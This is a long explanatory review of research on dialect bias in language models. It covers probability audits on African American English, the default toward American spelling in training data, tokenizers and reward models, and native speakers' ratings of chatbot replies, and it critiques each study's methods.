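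The word "best" in the question might have steered models toward "correct" English, so the researchers tried other wordings. When they asked for the most stylistically consistent ending, Phi-4 still chose the standard one 62.7 percent of the time. Where they cut the tweets mattered much more. In the main audit, they cut near the middle, at a point where the meaning shifts. When they cut at the midpoint instead, Phi-4's choice of AAE endings rose from 40.1 to 60.1 percent. They attribute this to how the pieces join and give the log-probability scores more weight than the multiple-choice results. The multiple-choice results are weak evidence about any single model because they can reverse when the cut moves by a few words.

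Gemma-3's results are the hardest to interpret, because it picked AAE endings most often in the main audit but also had the largest log-probability preference for standard English of the six models, 89.3 against 34.9 for Llama. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that prompting a model and measuring its probabilities directly often give different results. Asking a model which word is likely to come next tests both its predictions and its ability to report them. Showing a model both versions may also affect its answer. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models that rated the writers of tweets on 12 traits were more biased against AAE when they saw the AAE and standard versions together.

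Neither point explains why Gemma-3's multiple-choice result fell from 63.4 percent in the main audit to 42.9 percent in the test pairs. The paper's only explanation is that the steering experiments used separate splits of the corpus, so the absolute values are not directly comparable. But the margin of error on the lower figure is about 2 points, and random splits of one corpus should not differ by 20 points. DeepSeek-R1's results changed too. Its choices did not depend on the opening in the main audit, but clearly did in the test pairs. Something else probably differed between the two tests. On the test pairs, all six models picked the standard ending more often than the AAE one, so the exceptions in the main audit may not be real.

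### Double negatives and other triggers

The researchers also sorted the tweets by AAE feature, using a list of set phrases in four classes. Auxiliary forms include "we was" and "finna" (about to), aspectual forms include "he be", preverbal forms include "ain't" and "she done", and syntactic forms include "ain't nobody" and "can't nobody". Standard English had the advantage in all four classes, and in every model its advantage was largest for the syntactic class, which consists mainly of negative concord.

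The list is rough. It misses the double negative in "I ain't doing no dishes" because another word separates "ain't" from "no", so that tweet would count only as an example of "ain't". The syntactic class also includes "he don't", which is a matter of verb agreement, and the auxiliary class includes "wanna" and "gonna", which Americans of every background use. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) defines negative concord more fully and includes sentences such as "nobody don't say nothing".

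The four classes also contain different tweets. The log-probability score is a sum over every token in the ending, so a class with longer tweets or odder spelling would score higher even if its grammar made no difference. A cleaner test would change one feature at a time, as linguists already do when they test models with minimal pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied." *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes a collection of 67,000 such pairs.

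Models may understand a feature even when they strongly disfavor it. Deas and colleagues found that models seemed to interpret "ain't", double negation and habitual "be" correctly. Their mistakes often involved vocabulary, such as missing that "he faded" means "he's high", or words that look standard but have another meaning in AAE, such as "been" for the distant past.

### Does the dialect change how a model labels a tweet?

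The same audit includes a test with no endings to choose from. Each model labeled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers checked whether the AAE and standard versions got the same label. A different label might mean that the model reacted to the dialect, but it might also mean that the translation had changed the tone. The back-translations help to separate the two. The researchers' measure, conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), is

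cDGI = Pr(AAE label = standard label | AAE label = back-translation label)

The vertical bar means "given that". The measure counts only tweets that kept their label after being translated into standard English and back, and whose back-translation the native speakers found natural. A score of 1 would mean that switching to standard English never changed the label. The six models' scores ranged from 0.53 for Llama-3.1-70B to 0.87 for Gemma-3.

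The low end of that range is weak evidence about dialect, because Llama's labels are unstable. Llama gave the original tweet and its standard version the same label 46.8 percent of the time, but gave all three versions the same label only 27.8 percent of the time. So in about four out of ten cases where the first two labels agreed, Llama labeled the back-translation differently, even though it was in AAE like the original tweet. DeepSeek-R1 shows the same pattern. For Gemma-3 the two figures are 84.9 and 84.4 percent, so its labels rarely change without a change of dialect, and the remaining inconsistency is more likely to come from the switch to standard English.

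An older sentiment program that the researchers used to check the corpus gave both versions the same label for 81 percent of the tweets. When the labels differed, it rated the standard version more positive about two thirds of the time. The translator may have softened some tweets, but in 98 percent of their judgments, the native speakers said the translation preserved the sentiment. Groenwold and colleagues had also found that sentiment programs scored AAE tweets lower, on average, than standard versions written by people. This matters to a company that sorts customer messages by mood, but it concerns how programs score dialect and doesn't bear directly on the dialect chatbots use in replies.

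### Spelling, machine translation and tweets

Much of the perplexity gap could come from spelling. In one pair from the audit, the tweet capitalizes almost every word, begins "My Fone Kno Me So Well" and ends with "Hang Upp", while the translation has tidy spelling and punctuation. In another, the translator changed "bull ish" to "nonsense". A model may assign higher probability to the translations because of typing habits or swearing rather than dialect, since speakers of any dialect can write "Upp".

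*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that spelling alone can make a model find text less likely. Llama-3.1-70B had a perplexity of 9.4 on standard English questions and 17.5 on versions that AAE speakers had rewritten in their dialect. The researchers could raise the perplexity of the standard questions past that of the AAE versions by adding typos, so perplexity can't be used to tell dialect from bad typing. However, the larger models answered the AAE questions less accurately than misspelled standard questions with similar perplexity, so they did not treat AAE simply as misspelled English.

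Nonstandard spelling also gives the standard ending an advantage in any test that compares single strings, because standard English has one accepted spelling for most words and informal AAE often has several. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives "I'm going to" a 40 percent chance and divides the other 60 percent equally among "Imma", "Ima", "I'ma", "I'mma", "I'm gon" and "I'm finna". The standard form is then four times as likely as any one AAE form, even though the model would use an AAE form 60 percent of the time when writing freely.

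Machine translation may further bias the comparison toward the standard endings, because text written by one language model tends to be easy for another to predict, while the AAE endings came from people typing on Twitter. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Deas and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with standard versions written by AAE speakers. They also used a mixture of sources, so the gap is less likely to be limited to tweets. It does not seem limited to AAE either. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) found that dialect text in German, Italian and Arabic was generally harder to predict than the standard language.

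One strength of the design is that the AAE ending is what the person wrote, so a model that predicted AAE tweets well would often give it a higher probability than a paraphrase. The gaps are also large. On the test pairs, perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high for AAE endings after AAE openings as for standard endings after standard openings. Spelling and translation probably account for a good part of this, but nobody has measured how much.

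### From a likely ending to an answer

Completing someone's tweet is a different task from replying to it. A completion continues the user's own voice, so switching to standard English halfway through is odd, while a reply comes from someone else, who may use a different dialect. A model could therefore be excellent at continuing AAE and still answer every question in standard English. A model that assigns AAE a low probability could also reply in it if its system prompt instructs it to. The phrase "silently correct" in the paper's title is a little misleading, because the models did not edit anyone's text in the preference tests.

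The models' own continuations were less standard than the scores might suggest. The six models freely continued 200 AAE openings, and the three native speakers flagged 35.2 percent of the unmodified models' output as exaggerated, forced or stereotyped AAE. Plain standard English would hardly draw that complaint, so the models must have attempted the dialect fairly often and done it badly.

The continuation tests help explain the feature counts in chatbots' replies. If standard wording starts out much more likely and an AAE message only partly narrows the gap, a model that picks likely words will mostly write standard English unless something else steers it toward AAE. That fits the near-absence of AAE grammar in the replies that Fleisig and colleagues and Kou and colleagues studied, although it doesn't prove that the difference in likelihood causes it.

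A probability gap does not measure prejudice either. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models had lower perplexity on AAE than smaller ones but associated its speakers more strongly with negative stereotypes. Lower perplexity on a dialect evidently does not make a model less biased against its speakers. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), however, found that perplexity and bias rose together when it compared dialects with one another.

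These tests also can't be run on many of the most widely used chatbots, because the tests require access to a model's probabilities. Deas and colleagues had to leave ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their prediction test because OpenAI did not provide those models' probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI later restricted access to the probabilities of another of its models, two days before a conference accepted their paper.

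## Where the American default enters: training data, tokenizers and reward models

If a model assigns a higher probability to standard wording from the start, the reason must lie in how developers built it. Two preferences need explaining: one for American over British English, although both are standard varieties, and one for standard English over dialects such as African American English (AAE). *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) traces the first preference from the training text to the finished answer. Research on the second is more scattered but covers most of the same stages.

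### "Color" and "colour" in the training text

Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of words, such as "color" and "colour" or "elevator" and "lift". Roughly four fifths of the pairs differ only in spelling. They counted both words of each pair in six collections of text that developers use for pretraining, and calculated

American share = American count ÷ (American count + British count)

| Collection | Kind of text | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
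|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Unpublished novels | 87% | 75% |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia | 73% | 61% |
| C4 | Web pages | 75% | 67% |
| RefinedWeb | Web pages | 77% | 68% |
| RedPajama (sample) | Mixed | 76% | 66% |
| Dolma (sample) | Mixed | 77% | 68% |

American spellings lead by about three to one in most of the collections. Nayeem and Rafiei call this overrepresentation, but their statistical test compares the counts with an even split, and it is hard to say what a fair share would be. The United States has about five times the population of the United Kingdom, but schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and many other countries follow British spelling.

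The vocabulary figures are rougher than the spelling figures because the count ignores meaning. "Lift" counts as British even in "lift the box". In one post-training dataset, the researchers dropped the pair "mail" and "post" because "post" usually meant a message on a website. The spelling figures are also imprecise, because some British publishers, including Oxford University Press, prefer "organize" to "organise".

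The researchers also searched 21 public post-training datasets and found 28.9 million occurrences of words on their list, of which 76.17 percent were American. The American share ranged from 65 percent in Databricks Dolly 15k to 90 percent in WizardLM Evol-Instruct v2. Post-training text, which teaches a model to be an assistant, is probably more American than pretraining text. When each word pair has equal weight, as the pretraining figures appear to give it, the American share of spellings averages 89 percent across the post-training datasets and 78 percent across the pretraining collections. The overall figure of 76.17 percent is close to the pretraining figures, but it pools all occurrences, and 37 percent of them come from a single dataset, OpenOrca.

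Chatbots may default to American English partly because they learn from other chatbots. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) describes three widely used datasets, OpenOrca, Alpaca and ShareGPT, as synthetic, meaning that models wrote the example answers. If those answers use American spelling, the next model can learn it from them.

### What tokenizers add

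A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a model reads and writes. Developers build it from letter sequences that recur in a large sample of text, so common words tend to get their own token and rarer words are split into several. In Yang's (2026) example from *The Dialect Tax*, "building" might be one token and "buildin'" three.

Nayeem and Rafiei ran nine tokenizers on their word list. British vocabulary took 13 to 19 percent more tokens than the American equivalents. For spelling, eight tokenizers used about 3 to 5 percent more tokens for the British forms, and the ninth showed no significant difference. British spellings tend to be longer ("colour", "programme", "travelling"), which may explain some of this gap.

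GPT-4's tokenizer uses 2.64 tokens on average for a British vocabulary word and 2.27 for its American equivalent, so ten such words in an email would add only about four tokens. A model's country of origin also doesn't reliably predict how its tokenizer behaves. StableLM-2 comes from a British developer but splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4 does, evidently because it reuses the same token vocabulary.

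Yang found that AAE took an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than standard American English. But when a rule-based program converted standard text into Indian and Singaporean English, the converted text took fewer tokens than the original. Token counts evidently don't track the stigma that a variety carries.

Yang then had nine models read text one character at a time instead of in the usual word pieces. The gap in accuracy between AAE and standard questions widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. So the way a tokenizer splits a question is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Tokenizers could still have contributed during training, because all nine models were trained on text split into the usual word pieces.

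### How likely a model finds "colour"

Nayeem and Rafiei also placed spelling pairs in bare sentences such as "This sentence uses the word colour" and measured each model's loss. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so it is also higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. To remove the effect of the tokenizer, they kept only pairs whose two sentences had the same number of tokens.

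Five small open models all had higher loss on the British sentences than on the American ones, both before and after post-training. The gap grew in every model after post-training, from between 0.19 and 0.30 per token to between 0.23 and 0.42.

Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.189 before post-training. In a seven-token sentence, this makes the American version e^(7 × 0.189), or about 3.8, times as likely as the British one. After post-training, the gap rose to 0.264 and the ratio to about 6.3. The first ratio is close to the three-to-one lead of American spelling in web text, so the model may simply have learned how common each spelling is. Favoring the more common spelling is also reasonable when, as here, the sentences don't indicate where the writer is from. Sentences already full of British spellings would better test for an American default.

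The results are also suspiciously neat. The British sentence had the higher loss in 100.0 percent of comparisons for every model, with more than 16,000 in all. I would expect some exceptions, because the full word list includes pairs such as "esthetic" and "aesthetic", where many Americans use the supposedly British form. Nayeem and Rafiei tested only what they call "core-quality" pairs, and this selection, or the rule about equal tokens, may have removed the exceptions. The gap also grew after post-training, but that might have nothing to do with dialect. Post-training could make models assign higher probability to common words in general, and the study didn't test other pairs of common and rare words.

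### A score for whole texts

Word pairs miss grammar and turns of phrase, so Nayeem and Rafiei devised a score called DIALIGN. It cuts a text into all its overlapping phrases of two to five words, then discards phrases that contain a name or consist entirely of very common words such as "of the". For each remaining phrase, it looks up the frequency in American books (A) and in British books (B), using Google Books data from 1950 to 2022. It then calculates

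log ratio = log₂(A ÷ B)

weight = |A − B| ÷ (A + B)

The log ratio is positive for phrases that are more common in American books and negative for phrases that are more common in British books. The weight is close to 0 when a phrase is about equally common in both and close to 1 when nearly all its uses are in one or the other. DIALIGN multiplies the weight by 1.5 if the phrase contains a word from the list of pairs.

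Suppose a text has only two usable phrases, with these invented frequencies per million:

| Phrase | American books | British books | Log ratio | Weight | Log ratio × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| favorite color | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.78 × 1.5 = 1.17 | 3.5 |
| at the weekend | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |

DIALIGN adds up the American and British evidence separately, ignoring the minus signs, and divides each total by the sum of the two. The American score is 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 1.2), or 0.74, and the British score is 0.26, so DIALIGN classifies the text as American, although one of its two phrases is British.

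DIALIGN extracts 190 overlapping phrases from a 50-word text before filtering. A single use of "color" can appear in 14 of them, so spelling still has a large influence on a score that was meant to capture more than spelling. DIALIGN also discards any phrase missing from either set of books, so it loses wording that only one variety uses.

Nayeem and Rafiei checked the score on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's US news and half from the BBC's coverage of England. The score classified 93 percent of them correctly. But the two outlets differ in house style and subject matter as well as nationality. A report about a county council, whoever wrote it, will contain phrases that are more common in British books, even after names are removed. Passages by American and British writers on the same subjects would be a stricter test.

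### Asking for English and asking for British English

The researchers then had ten models answer 300 search-engine questions and 300 questions from a Reddit forum in about 50 words each. They asked for every answer once in "English" and once in "British English". The table shows the percentage of answers that DIALIGN classed as American.

| Model | Search questions, English | Search questions, British English | Reddit questions, English | Reddit questions, British English |
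|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 51% | 75% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69% | 46% | 68% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 74% | 48% | 72% | 39% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Velvet-2B | 73% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Falcon3-7B | 74% | 66% | 66% | 63% |

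By default, 66 to 79 percent of the answers counted as American. When the researchers asked for British English, 30 to 70 percent still did. The three smallest models hardly changed, which may reflect a limited ability to follow instructions more than a preference for American English. All ten models are older than today's leading chatbots.

DIALIGN also classed 72 to 80 percent of documents sampled from the six pretraining collections as American. By this measure, the models' answers are about as American as the kind of text they were trained on.

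That is a little surprising, because Nayeem and Rafiei set the models to choose the likeliest token at every step. A model that gives "color" a 75 percent chance would then write "color" every time. The likely explanation is that most 50-word answers contain few words that differ between the varieties, especially as the researchers had removed all questions containing any word on their list. DIALIGN then has to rely on faint differences in phrase frequency, which partly reflect the subject. The quarter or so of answers that it classed as British probably would not seem British to a reader. The study does not score human answers to the same questions, which would have shown how much of the American lean comes from the subject matter.

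### How little AAE the pretraining text contains

AAE is far rarer than British English in pretraining data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining collections with a classifier based on tweets. In 11 of them, the classifier labeled between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents as AAE, including 0.07 percent in C4. The share was even lower in the other collection, which was limited to educational text.

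Many of those documents were not AAE either. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample from C4. They found AAE features in 45 percent of the documents that the classifier had rated 50 to 60 percent likely to be AAE, but in only 23 percent of those rated above 90 percent. Many of the documents without AAE features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, and one was in Hawaiian Creole. The classifier presumably also misses AAE in documents mostly in standard English, so the true share of AAE is uncertain, but it is clearly very small.

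The AAE that does appear in the training data doesn't represent everyday use very well. About 12 percent of the labeled C4 documents shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The reviewers thought 51 percent of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts, including one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". The reviewers also judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, though their agreement about which ones was no better than chance. Such material may help explain why native speakers found so many models' attempts at AAE forced or exaggerated, but nobody has tested the connection.

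Filtering makes the shortage of AAE text worse. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a block list. Counts from Deas and colleagues imply that this removed 37 percent of the documents labeled as AAE but less than 8 percent of all documents. Reviewers did find fewer inappropriate texts in the filtered version, as the developers intended.

Newer filters use models to score a page's language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, and 13 gave AAE web pages lower average scores than pages in standard English. The number of AAE pages a filter would remove depends on the cutoff a developer sets. Most of the filters scored transcripts of spoken AAE higher than tweets or lyrics, but the web has few such transcripts. The choice of sources may therefore matter more than the filters.

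The rarity of AAE would matter less if models could easily apply what they learn from standard text to it. Yang tested this by calculating how training on a given text would change a model's parameters. The changes for the AAE and standard versions of the same question had an average similarity of 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The figure for two unrelated standard questions was 0.57, though it was probably raised by the format and conventional spelling that questions from one test share. Deleting 15 percent of the letters from a standard question had almost the same effect as putting it into AAE (0.36), which suggests that models treat AAE partly as damaged text.

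### Reward models

A reward model that gives dialect lower scores could train a chatbot to avoid dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used automatic rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English. The models' accuracy in picking the better answer fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one model scored an answer that gave a PIN higher than a refusal, although it had scored the refusal higher in standard English.

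Mire and colleagues also kept the prompt in AAE and compared scores for the same answer in both dialects. All 17 reward models scored the standard answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. With a standard English prompt, the advantage was 0.39 to 0.96. The reward models therefore favored standard English answers whichever dialect the user wrote in.

The weak point is the automatically generated AAE. The rules respell words to suggest pronunciation, and in one answer they turned "upload" into "uploat", which a reward model could fairly score as a typo. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine reward models favored AAE, six favored standard English and two had no clear preference. But most of those texts were tweets, and they came without prompts, so they differed from what reward models normally score. The evidence that reward models favor standard answers for AAE users therefore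 comes entirely from artificial dialect.

Yang's results for ten reward models seem to disagree with those of Mire and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Mire and colleagues measured how reward models react to dialect in the answer, while Yang changed the dialect of the user's question and kept the answer the same. Most of the models' scores changed slightly, and the direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher after standard English for questions about algorithms and higher after AAE for logic and planning.

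### Before and after post-training

Kou and colleagues followed ten open models through each published stage of post-training. They used the same convergence ratio as for the commercial chatbots, with 1 for a full match and 0 for none. OLMo-2-7B's ratio for British spelling was 0.171 before post-training. Training on example answers lowered it to 0.120, and preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, lowered it to 0.058. For AAE, the ratio was only 0.022 before post-training and then fell almost to zero.

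In this model, the difference between matching British spelling and matching AAE already existed after pretraining, and post-training made the model match both less. Preference tuning also made all ten models less likely to match casual standard English. That tuning used pairs of answers directly, without a separate reward model, so the effect doesn't require a biased reward model.

Kou and colleagues measured how much the same tuning favored replies in the user's variety of English over replies in standard English. After they adjusted for how likely each reply was before tuning, all ten models showed a stronger preference for matching British and Australian spelling than for matching AAE and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Without the adjustment, one model showed the opposite pattern. The difference may reflect prestige, or it may arise because changing spelling is a different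 kind of task from changing grammar.

In 2024, Ryan and colleagues found a different dialect gap after post-training in models with seven billion parameters. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues to a secret word, then tried to guess the word. Before post-training, their accuracy on American, Indian and Nigerian speakers' transcripts differed by about 1 percentage point. Post-training improved accuracy for all three groups, but most for Americans, and the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points, mostly because of training on example answers. The small initial gap means little because the untuned models guessed only about 5 to 8 percent of the words. The test also measures how well models understand a dialect, not which dialect they reply in.

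### Whether the training text is the cause

The findings are consistent with a simple explanation in which American and standard forms dominate the training text, models learn to assign them higher probability, and post-training on similar text strengthens that tendency. But most of the evidence is a set of imbalances that all favor these forms. Because the pretraining collections all lean American to a broadly similar degree, comparing them reveals little about whether less American text would produce a less American model.

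A direct test would be to train two models from scratch on the same text, with the American and British spellings swapped in one copy. None of these studies did that, and Yang trained no models. Kou and colleagues came closest. They repeated the preference tuning of a small model with added examples that favored dialect replies, and the model's replies changed only when those examples made up a third of the data. This shows that training data can shift the default, but not that the existing data created it. Dialect was scarce in the existing data. A program flagged it in fewer than 1 percent of the prompts in two preference datasets, and the true share is probably lower because the program is prone to false alarms.

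The results for British English also have limited bearing on other varieties. British English is a standard with its own dictionaries and publishers, and it accounts for about a quarter of the spellings that Nayeem and Rafiei counted in web text. A developer could make a model more British by giving more weight to existing text. Much less text is available in AAE, and a good part of it is lyrics, advertising or imitation.

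## How native speakers rate the replies

In the second part of their 2024 study, Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers of the same ten varieties rate replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI has long since superseded. The ratings show how replies come across to people who speak the dialect, whereas feature counts and probabilities show only which English a model tends to produce.

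### What the raters saw

The researchers kept only the exchanges where the message or reply contained at least one dialect feature. They then collected new replies with an instruction to match the sender's "dialect, formality, and tone". Each rater saw twelve messages with their replies, in random order.

| Model | Instruction | Replies per rater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Reply as the recipient | 6 |
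| GPT-3.5 | Reply as the recipient and match the sender | 3 |
| GPT-4 | Reply as the recipient and match the sender | 3 |

Each variety had at least 11 raters, with an average of 14.2. Together they rated 879 examples, about 88 per variety, and no reply had more than two raters. The researchers removed 14 people who didn't know the variety well enough, for example because they had not grown up around it.

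The raters scored nine qualities on five-point scales: comprehension, stereotyping, demeaning content, condescension, naturalness, formality, warmth, friendliness and respect. For naturalness, they judged whether the reply sounded like something they, their family or their friends would write, so the score partly measures whether the reply matches the dialect. Stereotyping covered stereotypes about the type of English or its speakers, so a reply in flawless standard English could count as stereotyping because of its content. The comprehension score is the raters' judgment of whether the reply showed full understanding of the message, not a test of the model.

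The raters knew that ChatGPT had written the replies. They had not written the messages themselves, so they were judging how condescending a reply was to somebody else.

### Replies without an instruction to match

The table compares GPT-3.5's default replies to the eight minoritized varieties with its replies to standard American and British English.

| Quality | Average rating for minoritized varieties |
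|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher |
| Comprehension | 9% lower |
| Naturalness | 8% lower |
| Respect | about 10% higher |

All six differences were statistically significant. Warmth and friendliness were similar for most varieties.

The percentages compare average ratings, so they don't mean that 25 percent more of the replies were demeaning. The same gap in points also becomes a larger percentage when the starting average is lower. In an invented example, demeaning content averages 1.6 for the standard varieties and 2.0 for the others, while comprehension averages 4.4 and 4.0. Both gaps are 0.4 points, but the first is 25 percent and the second only 9 percent. The percentages therefore can't show that demeaning content was a bigger problem than poor comprehension.

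Ratings also differed among the eight minoritized varieties. Raters found the replies to Indian and Jamaican English most demeaning, and those to Irish English and African American English (AAE) least. They found the replies to Jamaican and Singaporean English particularly condescending, though replies to all eight varieties were rated more condescending than replies to either standard variety. Indian English speakers also gave their replies the lowest ratings for warmth and friendliness and the highest for formality. Irish English speakers gave the highest ratings for warmth and friendliness, but they, along with speakers of Nigerian and Indian English, saw the most stereotyping.

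Naturalness ratings fell less than the counts of dialect features might suggest. GPT-3.5 used almost no dialect grammar in its replies, but Nigerian English speakers rated the replies to their dialect slightly more natural than speakers of the standard varieties rated theirs. Only speakers of Scottish, Indian, Singaporean and African American English gave clearly lower ratings. A reply can evidently sound like something a friend would write without containing much dialect.

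Contrary to the general pattern, raters did not find the replies to AAE more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties. Fleisig and colleagues had not expected this, given other evidence of bias against AAE. They suggest that OpenAI may have made a deliberate effort to improve its models for AAE speakers, though they don't know of one. The evidence they cite includes work by Hofmann and colleagues, who, however, measured the traits that models associate with AAE speakers. Those associations may not appear in a chatty reply to a tweet.

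The higher score for respect is also surprising, because raters found the replies more condescending and demeaning too. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that the raters may have heard standard English itself as respectful. A reply can also be both polite and condescending, for example when it courteously explains something obvious.

### Whether the groups' ratings are comparable

Each group rated only replies to its own variety of English. A gap between two groups' scores could therefore come from differences in the replies or in how the groups use the five-point scale.

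Speakers of minoritized varieties may have chosen answers nearer the middle of the scale. Most replies probably scored low for insults and high for comprehension, so mid-scale answers would raise the averages for demeaning content, stereotyping and condescension and lower those for comprehension and naturalness. All five headline gaps are in that direction. The higher ratings for respect and the stereotyping ratings for AAE don't fit this explanation, so it is unlikely to account for everything. Having every group rate a few identical replies would have helped to settle the question.

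Raters may also have understood the questions differently. Someone from Kingston will have heard stereotypes about Jamaican speech and can look for them in a reply, but a speaker of standard American English may be unable to think of any stereotypes about it and so choose 1.

A bigger problem is that the messages differed in kind as well as in dialect. The American and British messages were Reddit posts about cities, while most of the others were personal letters. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that the sources varied in formality, but the messages also called for different kinds of reply. A stranger can answer a question about renting a flat but can't supply the family news that a letter from a relative calls for. A sample reply to a Jamaican letter includes a made-up assurance that "mama" and eight named relatives are doing well. Replies like that could seem false or uncomprehending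 in any dialect. Because the two standard varieties were also the only two that came from Reddit, it's impossible to tell from the ratings how much of the difference is due to dialect and how much to the type of message.

The comparison also relies on few raters, about 14 per variety. The standard baseline therefore comes from roughly 28 people, and one unusually harsh rater could noticeably shift a group's average. The American and British groups were within a quarter of a point of each other on every quality except formality and demeaning content, so the largest headline gap uses a baseline on which the two standard groups disagreed. The researchers tested the gaps with t-tests, which assume independent ratings, but each person supplied a dozen ratings. If the tests did not account for this, they overstated how certain the gaps are.

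The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a paid survey website that was available in only some countries. Most of its users lived in Europe and North America, and people from countries it did not cover could take part only if they lived abroad. This could bias the ratings in either direction. A Nigerian in London may have grown used to British English and mind a standard reply less than someone in Lagos would, but they may also have met more prejudice about how Nigerians speak and notice it sooner.

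### Telling the model to match the writer

The results on imitation are more reliable because the same people rated replies with and without the instruction to match. A rater who scores one reply harshly will probably score the others harshly, so differences in how groups use the scale largely cancel out.

Instructing GPT-3.5 to write more like the sender made its replies worse in two ways. Stereotyping ratings rose by 9 percent across all varieties, and comprehension ratings fell by 6 percent. Speakers of standard and minoritized varieties reported similar changes. The replies also became 14 percent less formal, which some users might welcome. No other quality changed significantly, including naturalness, or how much the replies sounded like the sender's family and friends.

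GPT-3.5 received the same kind of messages under both instructions, so its ability to understand them presumably did not change. It may have focused on style and responded less fully to what the writer said.

When GPT-4 received the same instruction, raters scored its replies 10 percent higher than GPT-3.5's imitations for comprehension and 6 percent higher for warmth and friendliness. Its comprehension ratings were also higher than those for GPT-3.5's default replies. But stereotyping ratings rose by another 18 percent across all varieties, with increases of 14 percent for the minoritized varieties and 39 percent for the standard ones.

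The stereotyping rating for default replies to standard English is set at 100 to make the changes easier to follow. The other figures combine percentages reported by Fleisig and colleagues. The two marked "about" are less exact because one step in the calculation has to be inferred from the overall averages.

| Replies | Standard varieties | Minoritized varieties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, default | 100 | 119 |
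| GPT-3.5, told to match | about 104 | 131 |
| GPT-4, told to match | about 145 | 149 |

GPT-4 nearly closed the gap in stereotyping between the groups, but only because its replies to Americans and Britons became much more stereotyped. A company that tracked only the gap would mistake this for an improvement. Demeaning content also rose more for the standard varieties, by 25 percent compared with 1 percent for the others.

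The sharp rise for standard English also suggests that imitation in general risks exaggeration. A model imitating a British Reddit user can produce a caricature too. Because the instruction covered formality and tone as well as dialect, the study can't show how much of the stereotyping came from the dialect.

Nobody rated GPT-4's default replies, the kind most users get, so the study can't show whether they treated dialect speakers better or worse than GPT-3.5's did. In their blog post, Fleisig and colleagues warn that larger, newer models might make dialect discrimination worse, but their evidence comes entirely from replies in which the model was told to imitate the user.

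### From impressed to disturbed

The raters could also leave comments at the end of the survey. Some were pleasantly surprised. A Jamaican English speaker was "kind of impressed" by how much patois ChatGPT had understood, and a Nigerian English speaker was glad that it was almost "thinking and responding like people like me". But another Nigerian English speaker felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit".

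Singaporean English speakers complained about opposite faults. One found some replies too formal and "a little robotic", while another called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply "slightly cringeworthy". The first complaint seems to be about a default reply and the second about an imitation, but people commented only after rating all twelve replies, so it is often impossible to tell which ones they meant.

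One AAE speaker pointed out that people who speak AAE are used to code-switching, or changing how they speak to suit the situation, and that a chatbot can't do this. Another was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE, an objection that better grammar would not address, though it might satisfy the first speaker.

Speakers of standard English were mostly positive, but some found the replies stilted or "excessively friendly". ChatGPT's general manner may therefore explain some of what annoyed the other groups.

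### Later ratings

Later studies also suggest that native speakers rate heavy dialect poorly. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rewrite one speaker's side of 100 existing dialogues in light, medium or heavy AAE. That speaker had a role that a chatbot might play, such as a teacher or a doctor. Twelve students who had grown up with AAE and used it often then rated the results.

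A standard English version scored best on every quality of the conversation, and its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and for suiting the role. Light and medium AAE were about as inoffensive as standard English, while heavy AAE scored worst. The heavy versions respelled more than three words per turn to suggest pronunciation, which Finch and colleagues think probably made them seem exaggerated and offensive. The models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters said most of them sounded like a young man.

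Speech gave a different result. Eight AAE speakers rated spoken versions of the dialogues, and they gave an African American voice reading standard English higher ratings than a standard American voice reading the same words. They still rated the African American voice as warmer than the standard voice with standard wording when a little AAE was added to its lines. Speakers may therefore object to dialect in text partly because they dislike seeing an accent spelled out.

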